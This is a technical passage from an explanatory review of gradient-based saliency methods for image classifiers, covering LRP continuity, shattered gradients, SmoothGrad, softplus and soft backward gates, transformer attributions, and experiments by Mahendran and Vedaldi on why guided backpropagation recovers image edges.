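A single max-pooling unit can also compute the same function. The original LRP rule for pooling assigns the unit's whole output to the largest input, so the scores are again (1, 0) and then (0, 1.1). The proportional pooling rule that Montavon and colleagues recommend would give about (0.53, 0.47) and then (0.52, 0.58). Continuity therefore depends both on how the network computes its score and on the rule for dividing it.

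In deeper networks, the z+ rule stays continuous if the class score is positive, the biases are zero or negative, and there is no winner-take-all pooling. A jump could arise only where a unit's positive contributions all shrink to zero, because the shares then become undefined. But without a positive bias, a unit's activation cannot exceed the sum of its positive contributions. Its relevance is at most a fixed multiple of its activation, so the relevance must also shrink to zero.

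This argument fails when the bias is positive, because the bias can keep the unit active while the contributions approach zero. If two contributions are 0.001 and 0.002, they divide the relevance one to two. A tiny change in the image can swap them and reverse the shares, even though the relevance is large. Montavon and colleagues assume zero or negative biases when they derive the rule, and they advise developers to enforce this during training, which ordinary training does not do. Including the positive part of the bias in the denominator, as Arras and colleagues do, also removes the problem.

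Montavon and colleagues moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across a trained network's input and added up the pixel scores in each quarter of the image. The classifier's output varied little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input fluctuated strongly. Only the scores from the z+ family of rules changed reasonably continuously. This supports the claim about continuity in the image, but only for one small network and one digit. The quarter totals don't show how much of the digit each heatmap covered.

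Depth also affects how large the scores can become. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write LRP as a product of one matrix per layer, much as backpropagation multiplies matrices of derivatives. If the backward pass starts with a signal of 1, the z+ rule keeps every value between 0 and 1 at any depth. For α = 2 and β = −1, their worst-case bound on the range of values is 3 · 4ⁿ⁻¹ for n layers, which is 12 for two layers and 786,432 for ten. Unlike the corresponding bound for the gradient, neither bound depends on the size of the network's weights.

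Small values can still jump, so these bounds do not establish continuity. They do fit Montavon and colleagues' observation that the rule with α = 2 and β = −1 worked well on CaffeNet, an eight-layer network, but the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

### How masks multiply with depth

In a deep network, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is a sum over paths between the two, each of which runs through one unit per layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and zero otherwise. A change in one mask therefore affects many paths, because switching off a unit removes every path through it.

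Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how this affects the correlation between the gradients at two different inputs. Their result concerns fully connected networks with random weights, before any training. They assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, as if coin flips decided every mask. The calculation then has three steps:

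1. A path through L layers is active for one given input with probability 1/2ᴸ.
2. It is active for both inputs with probability 1/4ᴸ.
3. Weights on different paths are uncorrelated, so only the paths that both inputs share contribute to the correlation, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, 1/2ᴸ.

With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Balduzzi and colleagues call this effect shattering because gradients at different inputs come to resemble white noise, a sequence of unrelated random values.

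Two almost identical images share most of their masks, so the coin-flip assumption does not apply to them, but the same calculation can be adapted. If 99% of the units active for one image in each layer remain active for the other, the correlation after 50 layers is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. If 90% remain active, it is about 0.005. Even fairly similar images can therefore have nearly unrelated gradients if the network is deep enough.

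To compare nearby inputs directly, Balduzzi and colleagues also built random networks with a single input number and 200 rectifiers per hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise.

Skip connections, which define residual networks, reduce the effect. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the backward signal bypasses the rectifier and remains when the mask switches to 0. In the simplest residual network, the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. This is about 0.06 for ten layers and close to zero for 50.

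Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, makes the decline much slower. The correlation then falls roughly in proportion to 1/(β√L), where β scales down what each layer adds to the skip connection and is unrelated to the β in LRP. For 100 layers, the model of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1. Without skip connections, the correlation at that depth is indistinguishable from zero.

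They checked the pattern on convolutional networks with 2 to 50 layers, using batches of 256 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In the two-layer networks, the gradients for different photographs were clearly correlated. The correlations quickly disappeared with depth in networks without skip connections, but were still visible at 50 layers in residual networks with β = 0.1.

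These networks were untrained, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, so their figures do not describe the trained classifiers whose heatmaps people want to read. For trained networks, the evidence here consists of single examples. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* tracks the "barbell" score of VGG-16, an image classifier, over consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient changes much faster than the score.

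Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, made a smaller change. They gradually added noise to a photograph, stopping while a person still could not tell it from the original. The classifier gave the correct label at every step, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

### Noise across images and noise across pixels

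Shattering describes how the gradient changes between inputs, so it does not imply that the heatmap for a single image looks noisy. A linear classifier with weights of +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern has the same gradient for every image. Its signed heatmap is therefore a continuous function of the input image, but neighbouring pixels always have opposite scores. A single rectifier unit with the same weight at every pixel has a gradient heatmap that is uniform across the image, but the heatmap drops abruptly to zero when the unit switches off.

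Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the two kinds of noise are linked in practice, and that rapid fluctuations in the derivative cause the scattered dots in gradient heatmaps. They call for further evidence and leave open whether there are other causes. Their training proposals also treat the two separately. One penalises large derivatives to make the score itself smoother, and another penalises differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels to make the heatmap more coherent.

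*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three hypotheses from earlier work to explain the noise. One is that the gradients are discontinuous. Another is that the dots are accurate because the network relies on scattered pixels. The third is saturation, where the score has gone flat, so an important feature has a small derivative. Saturation could explain why parts of an object are missing from a map even when the gradient has no jumps.

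A comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* suggests that averaging gradients is not enough to make a heatmap spatially smooth. The paper uses file size as a rough measure of a heatmap's detail. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over inputs between a reference image and the actual one. Its heatmaps for VGG-16 averaged 5,795 bytes, even though each used 25 evaluations, while LRP heatmaps averaged 1,828 bytes. However, LRP differs from integrated gradients in many ways besides continuity, and a heatmap with one small bright spot would also produce a small file, so we can't tell from file size which method covers more of the object.

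A gradient heatmap with dots all over the picture, as in the scooter example, covers too much of the image. This is a different problem from covering too little, such as marking one headlamp and leaving out the wheels.

### From a jump to local features

Continuity does not guarantee coverage, as the linear classifier with five nonzero weights showed. To see what coverage depends on instead, we can apply a discontinuous and a continuous method to the same networks. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and four of these pixels belong to a headlamp. Network A has one rectifier unit, which adds up all 100 pixels and has a bias of −50. Network B also has one unit, which adds up only the four headlamp pixels and has a bias of −2. In each network, the unit's output is the class score. When the unit is active and no pixel is zero, the heatmaps mark the following pixels:

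| Network | Gradient saliency, which jumps at z = 0 | z+ rule, which does not |
|---|---|---|
| A, uses the whole car | All 100 car pixels | All 100 car pixels |
| B, uses the headlamp | 4 headlamp pixels | 4 headlamp pixels |

Changing the method makes no difference to coverage in either network, because coverage here depends entirely on which pixels the network uses.

The max(x₁, x₂) network supports the argument better. If the two pixels stand for two parts of an object, gradient × input marks only the stronger part, while the z+ rule marks both. Continuity requires some sharing here, because a rule that treats the pixels alike and gives the whole score to the larger one must jump when they tie. A continuous rule that treats them alike must give them equal scores at a tie.

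But continuity requires this only at the tie. A rule could give everything to the larger pixel unless the two were within 0.001 of each other, and still be continuous. The z+ rule shares relevance even between pixels as different as 1 and 0.5, which receive 0.75 and 0.25. Under LRP-0, the smaller pixel receives 0.25 through the unit that adds the pixels and −0.25 through the unit that subtracts it from the larger one, and these cancel. The z+ rule drops the negative contribution, so the smaller pixel keeps the 0.25.

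One argument for giving the smaller pixel this credit comes from the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is calculated by adding the pixels to a blank image in every possible order and averaging what each one adds to the score. The larger pixel adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, while the smaller pixel adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, the same as under the z+ rule. The wider heatmap is therefore a reasonable account of two parts that can substitute for each other, but continuity alone does not imply it.

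The argument that a discontinuous backward pass makes heatmaps local also depends on how trained classifiers behave. For a typical image, the active units must connect the score to only a few parts of the object, and slightly different images must activate units connected to other parts. Combining the signals from these neighbouring mask patterns would then cover more of the object than the gradient at any one image. If the masks that change between similar images instead affect paths to the same few parts, softening them would make the heatmap steadier without extending it to the rest of the object.

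## What changes when the hard gates are softened

If the 2015 argument is right that the jump in the mask keeps gradient heatmaps local, then making the gates gradual should make the heatmap highlight more of the object in the same network. Researchers have softened the gates in four ways, but mostly to make heatmaps less noisy or harder to manipulate, so their experiments test this prediction only indirectly.

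### Four ways to soften a gate

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the network as it is. It adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Here M(x) is the gradient heatmap for image x, and each repetition draws new noise from a normal distribution. As n grows, the average approaches the exact gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over noisy copies of the image. In the two-pixel network, the noise sometimes pushes the hidden unit across its threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 at each pixel, the unit is active in about 68% of the copies when z is 0.1 and in about 32% when z is −0.1. The mask's average therefore changes gradually with z, although the mask still jumps in every copy.

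Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, replace every rectifier with a rounded version called softplus, but only while they compute the heatmap:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

As β increases, softplus bends more sharply and gets closer to the rectifier. (This β is unrelated to the one in LRP.) Its derivative is 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues find that a β of about 1 works well. In the two-pixel network, β = 1 gives a gate of 0.52 at z = 0.1 and 0.48 at z = −0.1. But softplus also changes the forward pass. At z = 0.1 the hidden unit outputs 0.74 instead of 0.1, and in a deep network such changes affect every layer above. The heatmap is therefore the exact gradient of a network that has the classifier's weights but produces different scores.

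A third approach is to train the network with softplus from the start, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) do in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. The plain gradient then describes the classifier that makes the predictions, but its weights differ from those a rectifier network would learn.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften only the backward pass. The forward pass, and so every prediction, stays the same. At each rectifier they replace the mask with

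Φ(z/τ)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, and τ sets the width of the gate. With their default of τ = 0.6, the gate is about 0.57 at z = 0.1 and 0.43 at z = −0.1.

The formula comes from the same idea as SmoothGrad. Suppose that across images similar to the one in question, the unit's input is normally distributed with mean z and standard deviation τ. The unit is then active with probability Φ(z/τ), so the soft gate equals the mask's average over those images. Satkiewicz and colleagues also assume that units switch on and off independently. Without this assumption, the average of the products of gates, which a backward pass needs, may differ from the product of the average gates.

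With more than one hidden layer, the resulting heatmap is generally not the derivative of any function. The gates in the upper layers depend on activations that the lower rectifiers have cut off at zero, but the backward pass uses soft gates for those same rectifiers.

| Method | What it changes | What the heatmap describes | Gate at z = 0.1 | Gate at z = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Nothing | The class score | 1 | 0 |
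| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.15 | The image | The score averaged over noisy copies | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Softplus when explaining, β = 1 | Forward and backward pass | The score of a softplus network with the same weights | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Training with softplus | The classifier | The new classifier's score | Depends on the learned weights | Depends on the learned weights |
| Soft backward gate, τ = 0.6 | Backward pass | An approximate average of gradients near the image | 0.57 | 0.43 |

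Unlike the ε-rule and the z+ rule, all four methods let some signal through a unit whose z is negative. In the earlier deconvnet example, the second unit was inactive, with weights of 1 and −2 and a z of −0.8. The soft backward gate gives this unit a factor of 0.09, which changes the signed pixel scores from (0.57, −0.57) to (0.66, −0.75). If a softened heatmap covers more of an object, part of the increase may therefore come from units that did not contribute to the classification.

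### What averaging and softplus do to the heatmap

Smilkov and colleagues inspected heatmaps for 200 random images from Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found SmoothGrad's heatmaps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little further visible difference.

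Smilkov and colleagues call a heatmap "coherent" when the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. This is what we would expect if the method removes stray dots around the object, whereas under the 2015 argument, missing parts of the object should appear. Smilkov and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye, and they point out that noise may affect some textures more than others, which could also explain the improvement.

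The colour scale also affects how much of the object appears highlighted. A few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest, and if they set the scale, the heatmap can turn almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. Without this cap, a gradient heatmap could look extremely local even if the derivatives were substantial across the whole object.

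Softplus has a similar effect to SmoothGrad's averaging of gradients over noisy copies of the image. For a network with a single rectifier unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the softplus gradient is exactly what SmoothGrad would produce with unlimited samples and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but they report that the two methods produce visually similar heatmaps there, both much less noisy than the plain gradient. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

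Their main concern was stability. They altered images almost invisibly to make each heatmap match that of a different picture. For example, a photograph of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. They ran this attack on 100 images for each of six heatmap methods, using the classifier VGG-16. All the labels stayed the same, and the heatmaps closely resembled their targets.

The attack worked on the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. LRP here used the z+ rule in every layer except the first. That rule is continuous under the conditions described earlier, but evidently it can still change steeply enough for an attacker to exploit.

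Lowering β brought back the original heatmaps for all six methods, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed versions were less successful. For the gradient, Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that when two nearby images have the same score, their heatmaps, scaled to unit length, differ by at most βC times the distance between the images. The constant C depends on the weights, and the distance is measured along the surface of images that share that score. Halving β therefore halves the limit. The limit covers only how much the heatmap changes between such images, so it doesn't constrain which parts of the object the heatmap marks.

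One observation in their supplement comes closer to the 2015 prediction. As β falls, gradient heatmaps become more similar to those of LRP, guided backpropagation and a third method, pattern attribution. We would expect this if the jump in the mask were the main difference between the gradient and LRP. However, guided backpropagation keeps the mask, so the absence of a jump can't be what these methods have in common. Dombrowski and colleagues also don't measure whether the heatmaps cover more of the object as β falls.

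### Whether the grain belongs to the network

Mehrpanah and colleagues question whether a grainy heatmap needs repair. They think the grain shows that the network itself relies on fine detail, sometimes down to individual pixels. If so, smoothing the heatmap would hide that reliance.

They measure grain with the expected frequency. Any heatmap can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse patterns with a low frequency ω to fine ones with a high frequency. The power spectrum S(ω) gives the strength of each frequency, and the expected frequency is

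EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

Mehrpanah and colleagues scale S to sum to one, so EF is the average frequency in the heatmap. They also replace each pixel's score with its rank, so a few extreme values can't dominate.

They trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at two resolutions. To isolate the effect of the rectifier, they left out skip connections and batch normalisation. They stopped training at a fixed accuracy for each data set, from 60% on Imagenette to 80% on Fashion-MNIST, to compare networks of similar quality. With ten random seeds per data set, EF rose on average with β in all four settings, meaning that the gradient became grainier as the activation function got closer to a rectifier.

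On Imagenette, the gradient's EF was much lower for a softplus network with β = 0.9 than for the rectifier network (0.202 versus 0.390, in the paper's scaled units). Smilkov and colleagues had asked for further evidence that sharp changes in the derivative cause the visible noise, and this experiment provides it for small networks.

To express what smoothing loses, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap. They treat a smoothed heatmap as the gradient of some surrogate function f̃ that stands in for the real score f. The gap is the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

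G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The surrogate is unknown for most methods, so the absolute change in EF serves as an estimate of the gap. The table below gives the EF of several heatmaps, with this estimate in brackets. The values are averages over 1,000 images.

| Heatmap | Rectifier network, Imagenette | Softplus network, Imagenette | ResNet50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
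| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | Undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | Undefined |

SmoothGrad makes the rectifier network's heatmap much smoother but introduces a large gap. The softplus network's plain gradient is smoother still and has no gap, because it uses no surrogate. Guided backpropagation reduces the grain in the small rectifier network's heatmap but increases it in that of ResNet50, a much deeper classifier.

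LRP's heatmaps are about as grainy as the gradient's in both rectifier networks. This is less surprising for LRP-0, which equals gradient × input, or for the ε-rule with a small ε, which nearly equals it.

The gap estimate has a serious weakness for questions about coverage. Turning a heatmap upside down doesn't change its frequencies, so the estimated gap is zero even though the flipped heatmap marks the wrong pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that shifts and rotations don't affect the estimate. The estimate also uses the plain gradient as the ground truth, so the plain gradient gets a perfect result by definition.

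Their claim that networks use the fine detail has some support. When they removed the accuracy limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the networks with smaller β reached lower accuracy, as we would expect if fine detail helps classification. But part of the difference may come from training, because rectifier networks converge more easily and researchers know better how to initialise them. Grain also has sources other than rectifiers. Batch normalisation increased it considerably, while skip connections had only a slight effect, although earlier work on shattered gradients had found that they reduce noise.

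Even if the claim is right, a grainy heatmap doesn't mean the evidence is local. A classifier that recognises a dog by the texture of its fur relies on fine detail, but the fur may cover the whole animal.

### Softening only the backward pass

The soft backward gate is the closest of the four interventions to a controlled test, because it leaves the network, its score and the image unchanged. Satkiewicz and colleagues also justify it with an argument similar to the 2015 one. Suppose a score is the sum of two rectifier units, each of which detects one part of a larger feature. If the input to the second unit is slightly negative, the gradient contains only the first part, and a soft gate restores some of the second.

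But the second unit contributed nothing to the score. Its weights show what pattern it detects, and a slightly different image might have activated it, but the network didn't use that part as evidence in this image. The fuller heatmap is a reasonable indication of what would support this class in similar images, but it may not show what supported it here.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their soft version also replaces the pooling switches. In each window, it divides the signal in proportion to e^(z/τ), with τ = 0.3, so values of 1 and 0.9 receive about 58% and 42% of the signal. For ResNet50, the plain gradient and the soft version compared as follows:

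| Metric | Better if | Plain gradient | Soft backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Lower | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| Focus | Higher | 0.634 | 0.746 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 0.241 | 0.389 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Higher | 0.275 | 0.420 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Lower | 0.952 | 0.119 |

Infidelity measures how well a heatmap predicts what happens to the score when the image changes. For an image x, a heatmap e(x), a score s and a random change I, it is the average of

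(e(x) · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²

The first term, the sum of each pixel's heatmap value times the change in that pixel, is the predicted drop in the score. The rest is the actual drop. In the two-pixel network, changing the first pixel from 1 to 0 reduces the score by only 0.1, because the unit switches off, but the gradient predicts a drop of 1, so the squared error is 0.81. Setting the second pixel to 0 raises the score by 0.9, exactly as the gradient predicts.

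The experiment replaced square patches of the image with random values. Satkiewicz and colleagues first rescaled every heatmap by the factor that suited it best, so only the pattern of scores mattered. The fall from 83.3 to 6.0 shows that the soft pattern predicts the effect of large changes much better than the gradient does. The gradient describes tiny changes, so the gap partly reflects what the two heatmaps are meant to describe. The experiment didn't measure how much of an object either heatmap covers.

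Focus measures how much of the heatmap for a mosaic of several photographs falls on the tiles that show the target class. The rise from 0.634 to 0.746 means that less of the signal lands on unrelated photographs. Focus doesn't measure how the signal spreads within the correct tile, so a heatmap for "dog" that put all its signal on one dog's ear would get a perfect score.

Maximum sensitivity is the metric that tests continuity most directly. It measures the largest change in the heatmap across a sample of small changes to the image, as a fraction of the heatmap's size. The soft backward pass makes the heatmap steadier, lowering maximum sensitivity from about 95% to 12%.

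Satkiewicz and colleagues varied the widths of the two kinds of gate separately. When they made the pooling rule almost as hard as the original, ResNet50's infidelity barely changed (5.8), but Focus fell to 0.714 and maximum sensitivity rose to 0.332. The pooling switches therefore cause some of the instability, while most of the improvement in infidelity must come from softening the rectifier gates. Wider rectifier gates did not always improve Focus, which rose from 0.687 at τ = 0.3 to 0.746 at τ = 0.6, then fell to 0.717 at τ = 1.

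Soft gates and SmoothGrad compute different things in practice, although the formula's justification suggests that a soft gate could replace SmoothGrad with less computation. SmoothGrad reached a Focus of 0.640 on ResNet50, hardly better than the plain gradient, and an infidelity of 66.9. The methods may differ because the units don't switch independently, or because a τ of 0.6 corresponds to much more noise than SmoothGrad used.

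The wider results are mixed. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested three networks and four procedures, including SmoothGrad with either plain or soft gradients, on five metrics, for a total of 60 comparisons. The new backward pass was better in 46, worse in seven and inconclusive in seven, judged by 95% confidence intervals with no adjustment for the number of comparisons. Infidelity and Focus improved in every case. Six of the seven worse results were in the two correlation metrics, which measure whether changing higher-scoring pixels has a larger effect on the classification.

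In another experiment, Satkiewicz and colleagues repeatedly changed an image in the direction of the soft heatmap for a chosen class, recomputing the heatmap at each step. After ten steps towards "ostrich", photographs without ostriches had acquired ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, and it may be one for studying what a network has learned about a class. But it is also a reason for caution about the 2015 claim, because recognisable object parts can come from the network's weights even when the picture doesn't contain them.

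### Transformers, which have no hard gates to soften

Many newer classifiers don't use the mask. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. In each layer, attention replaces every token with a weighted average of information from all tokens, using weights that the network computes from the image. The usual activation function is GELU, a smooth function that multiplies z by Φ(z). The factor Φ(z) equals the soft backward gate with τ = 1.

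If the jump in the mask were the main reason for local heatmaps, the plain gradient of a transformer should be less local. The available measurements give little support for this:

- In Mehrpanah and colleagues' results, the gradient of a vision transformer on ImageNet is less grainy than that of ResNet50, with an EF of 0.222 against 0.263. But when they trained two versions of the transformer on Imagenette, the one with rectifiers had a slightly lower EF than the one with GELU, 0.239 against 0.248. The theory predicts the opposite. They conclude that the transformer design matters more than the activation function.
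- Satkiewicz and colleagues tested a pyramid vision transformer (PVT), which represents the image in finer detail than a standard vision transformer. Its plain gradient had a Focus of 0.557, between VGG's 0.544 and ResNet50's 0.634. Its maximum sensitivity was 1.034, worse than in either rectifier network.

These networks differ in many ways, and the numbers don't measure coverage. Still, the PVT result shows that smooth activation functions alone don't produce stable gradients.

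Attention is one possible reason. For example, a layer might output a weighted average of two pixels, a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, where the weight a = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x₁ − x₂))) favours the brighter pixel. For pixels of 1 and 0.9, a is 0.73, so if the weights are held fixed, the pixels' influences are 0.73 and 0.27. But brightening the first pixel also increases its weight, and the gradient includes this effect, so the derivatives are 0.93 and 0.07. The gradient is almost as one-sided as it would be with max pooling, although every function in the layer is smooth.

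Layer normalisation adds a similar effect. It subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their spread, so changing one value also changes how the others are scaled. The gradient again combines a value's direct effect with its effect on how the layer normalises the token's other values.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separate the two effects. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on the input X, and B is a constant. The derivative then has two parts:

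DF = L(X) + (the change in L as X changes) · X

They call the first part the effective transformation and the second the operator variation. In the attention example, the effective transformation is (0.73, 0.27). Multiplied by the pixel values, it gives 0.73 and 0.24, which add up to the output of 0.97. Gradient × input adds up to 0.99, whereas in a rectifier network without biases it would add up to the output. In a rectifier network the operator variation is zero except at the jumps, so the distinction made no difference there.

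Satkiewicz and colleagues also keep only the effective transformation. They softened no gates on PVT, so the experiment tests the effect of ignoring changes in the attention weights, the normalisation and the activation gates during the backward pass. Infidelity fell from 8.9 to 6.3 and Focus rose from 0.557 to 0.617. But stability, which had improved greatly on ResNet50, got slightly worse on PVT, with maximum sensitivity rising from 1.034 to 1.066.

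Softening the gate further didn't help PVT much either. Doubling the width of the GELU gate made all five metrics worse. Making the gate harder by halving its width improved four of the five, including Focus, which rose to 0.637. A softer gate is evidently not better in every network.

Wróbel and colleagues find that the effective transformation still produces poor heatmaps for standard vision transformers. Cutting the image into patches leaves a grid-like pattern in the pixel scores, and attention adds patterns of its own. These artifacts are much the same from image to image, so they provide little information about a particular classification. To remove them, DAVE rotates or shifts the image slightly, computes the heatmap, reverses the movement in the heatmap, and averages the results over many such movements. The average keeps the scores that move with the object and blurs those that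 stay with the grid. DAVE also averages over added noise, much as SmoothGrad does, and finally multiplies the result by the pixel values.

LRP also needs new rules for transformers, because its original rules don't cover how to divide relevance among attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues introduced such rules in 2024 as AttnLRP, which Wróbel and colleagues describe as redistributing relevance through the softmax that produces the weights. Wróbel and colleagues show an example in which a rotation of 5 degrees and a shift of a few pixels change the features that AttnLRP highlights, while DAVE's highlights stay consistent. The example comes from the developers of a competing method, so it is weak evidence about AttnLRP in general. But it suggests that a rule designed to spread relevance through a smooth network can still give results that depend on where the object falls on the patch grid.

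## Where whole-object outlines come from, and whether they depend on the class

According to the 2015 argument, deconvnet's heatmaps are fuller because it omits the mask, but deconvnet also adds backward rectification. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) made the two changes separately and checked whether the resulting pictures depend on the class at all.

### Eight backward passes through one network

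At every rectifier, Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the mask, backward rectification, both or neither. At every max-pooling layer, they either used the pooling switches or sent the signal to the centre of the window, whichever position had won. Together these options give eight backward passes. They ran all eight on the same photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. With the pooling switches in use, the results were:

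| | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| With backward rectification | Guided backpropagation: clear edges, sharpest picture | Deconvnet: edges, but less sharp |
| Without backward rectification | Gradient: fuzzy, edges missing | Signal passes unchanged: edges missing |

Only passes with backward rectification recovered the edges of the image. This is evidence against the mask as the cause of the missing structure, because guided backpropagation keeps the mask and gave the sharpest picture of all. The edges were also missing when the signal passed through the rectifier unchanged, which removes the mask.

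The pooling switches made less difference. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture even when the signal was sent to the centre of each pooling window, and Mahendran and Vedaldi consider that picture arguably crisper than the one from ordinary deconvnet.

Mahendran and Vedaldi judged these pictures by eye, and their paper shows all eight for only one photograph. Their deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those of Zeiler and Fergus, possibly because Zeiler and Fergus used a custom network that Mahendran and Vedaldi couldn't obtain.

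A heatmap without edges can still cover the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe gradient heatmaps as well localised but lacking structure, and deconvnet heatmaps as accurate about edges and shapes but less localised. To measure the difference, they used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-marked foreground objects. They passed each heatmap to GrabCut, a program that expands a rough indication of an object into a full segmentation. They then compared the segmentation with the marked object using intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

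| Source of the heatmap | Correct pixels, AlexNet | Intersection over union, AlexNet | Correct pixels, VGG-16 | Intersection over union, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82.8% | 57.1% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 55.6% | 83.3% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 75.9% | 48.3% | 76.5% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob, same for every image | 79.0% | 46.3% | 79.0% | 46.3% |

The gradient did about as well as guided backpropagation, despite its missing edges. Deconvnet did slightly better than the fixed blob on one measure and worse on the other. GrabCut fills in much of the object by itself, so these scores mainly measure whether a heatmap points to the right region, not how much of the object it covers. Mahendran and Vedaldi also suspect that GrabCut works better with a diffuse heatmap, because a sharp outline can leave holes in the segmentation. Still, if removing the mask brought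 out the whole object, we would expect the opposite result.

Only 215 of the 445 object categories in these photographs were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. The heatmaps could therefore help locate objects for which the networks had no class score.

### Swapping the class without changing the picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi then tested whether the starting point of the backward pass affects the picture. They kept the masks and pooling switches from one forward pass through AlexNet and began the backward pass at the most active unit, at another unit chosen at random, or at a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures from deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient all barely changed. The differences were smallest when the pass began in the deepest layers, where each unit stands for a class.

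They conclude that the masks and switches determine most of the heatmap. The gradient and guided backpropagation highlight whatever foreground object the network detected during the forward pass, regardless of the class. Deconvnet, which lacks the masks, responds almost uniformly across the image. The masks therefore seem to help these methods separate the object from the background.

Mahendran and Vedaldi trained other networks to reconstruct the photograph using the masks and switches, to measure how much of the image these preserve. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone, and using both lowered it by another 15% compared with the switches alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the information in the masks and switches to the phase of a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Phase records where the waves fall, and the image's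 edges remain visible if we keep the phase but randomise the strength of each wave.

### How backward rectification recovers the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, by Nie, Zhang and Patel, derives this effect mathematically. It begins with a network of one convolutional layer and a rectifier, with random weights. Since the network has learned nothing, any recognisable object in its heatmap must come from the image and the method.

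A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the image is a single patch of two pixels, with values 1 and 0. The network has four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter feeds two hidden units, whose output weights are 1 and −1.

1. In the forward pass, the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) give z = 1 and the other two give z = −1. Four of the eight units are active, and their contributions to the class score cancel, so the score is 0.
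2. Guided backpropagation keeps the active units with a positive output weight. It adds up their filters, (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the brightness.
3. The gradient also keeps the active units with a negative output weight. These subtract another (2, 0), so the result is (0, 0).
4. Deconvnet keeps every unit with a positive output weight, including the inactive ones. The four filters add up to (0, 0).

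Guided backpropagation therefore returns the patch even though the class score is zero. If another class has all the output weights reversed, the result is still (2, 0), because each filter again has one unit with a positive weight.

With many random filters, the active ones point in roughly the same direction as the patch. When we add them up, their differences cancel and the sum resembles the patch. The class affects only which of these filters have positive output weights, and a random half of them has nearly the same average as the rest. Repeating this for every patch and reassembling the patches recovers the image.

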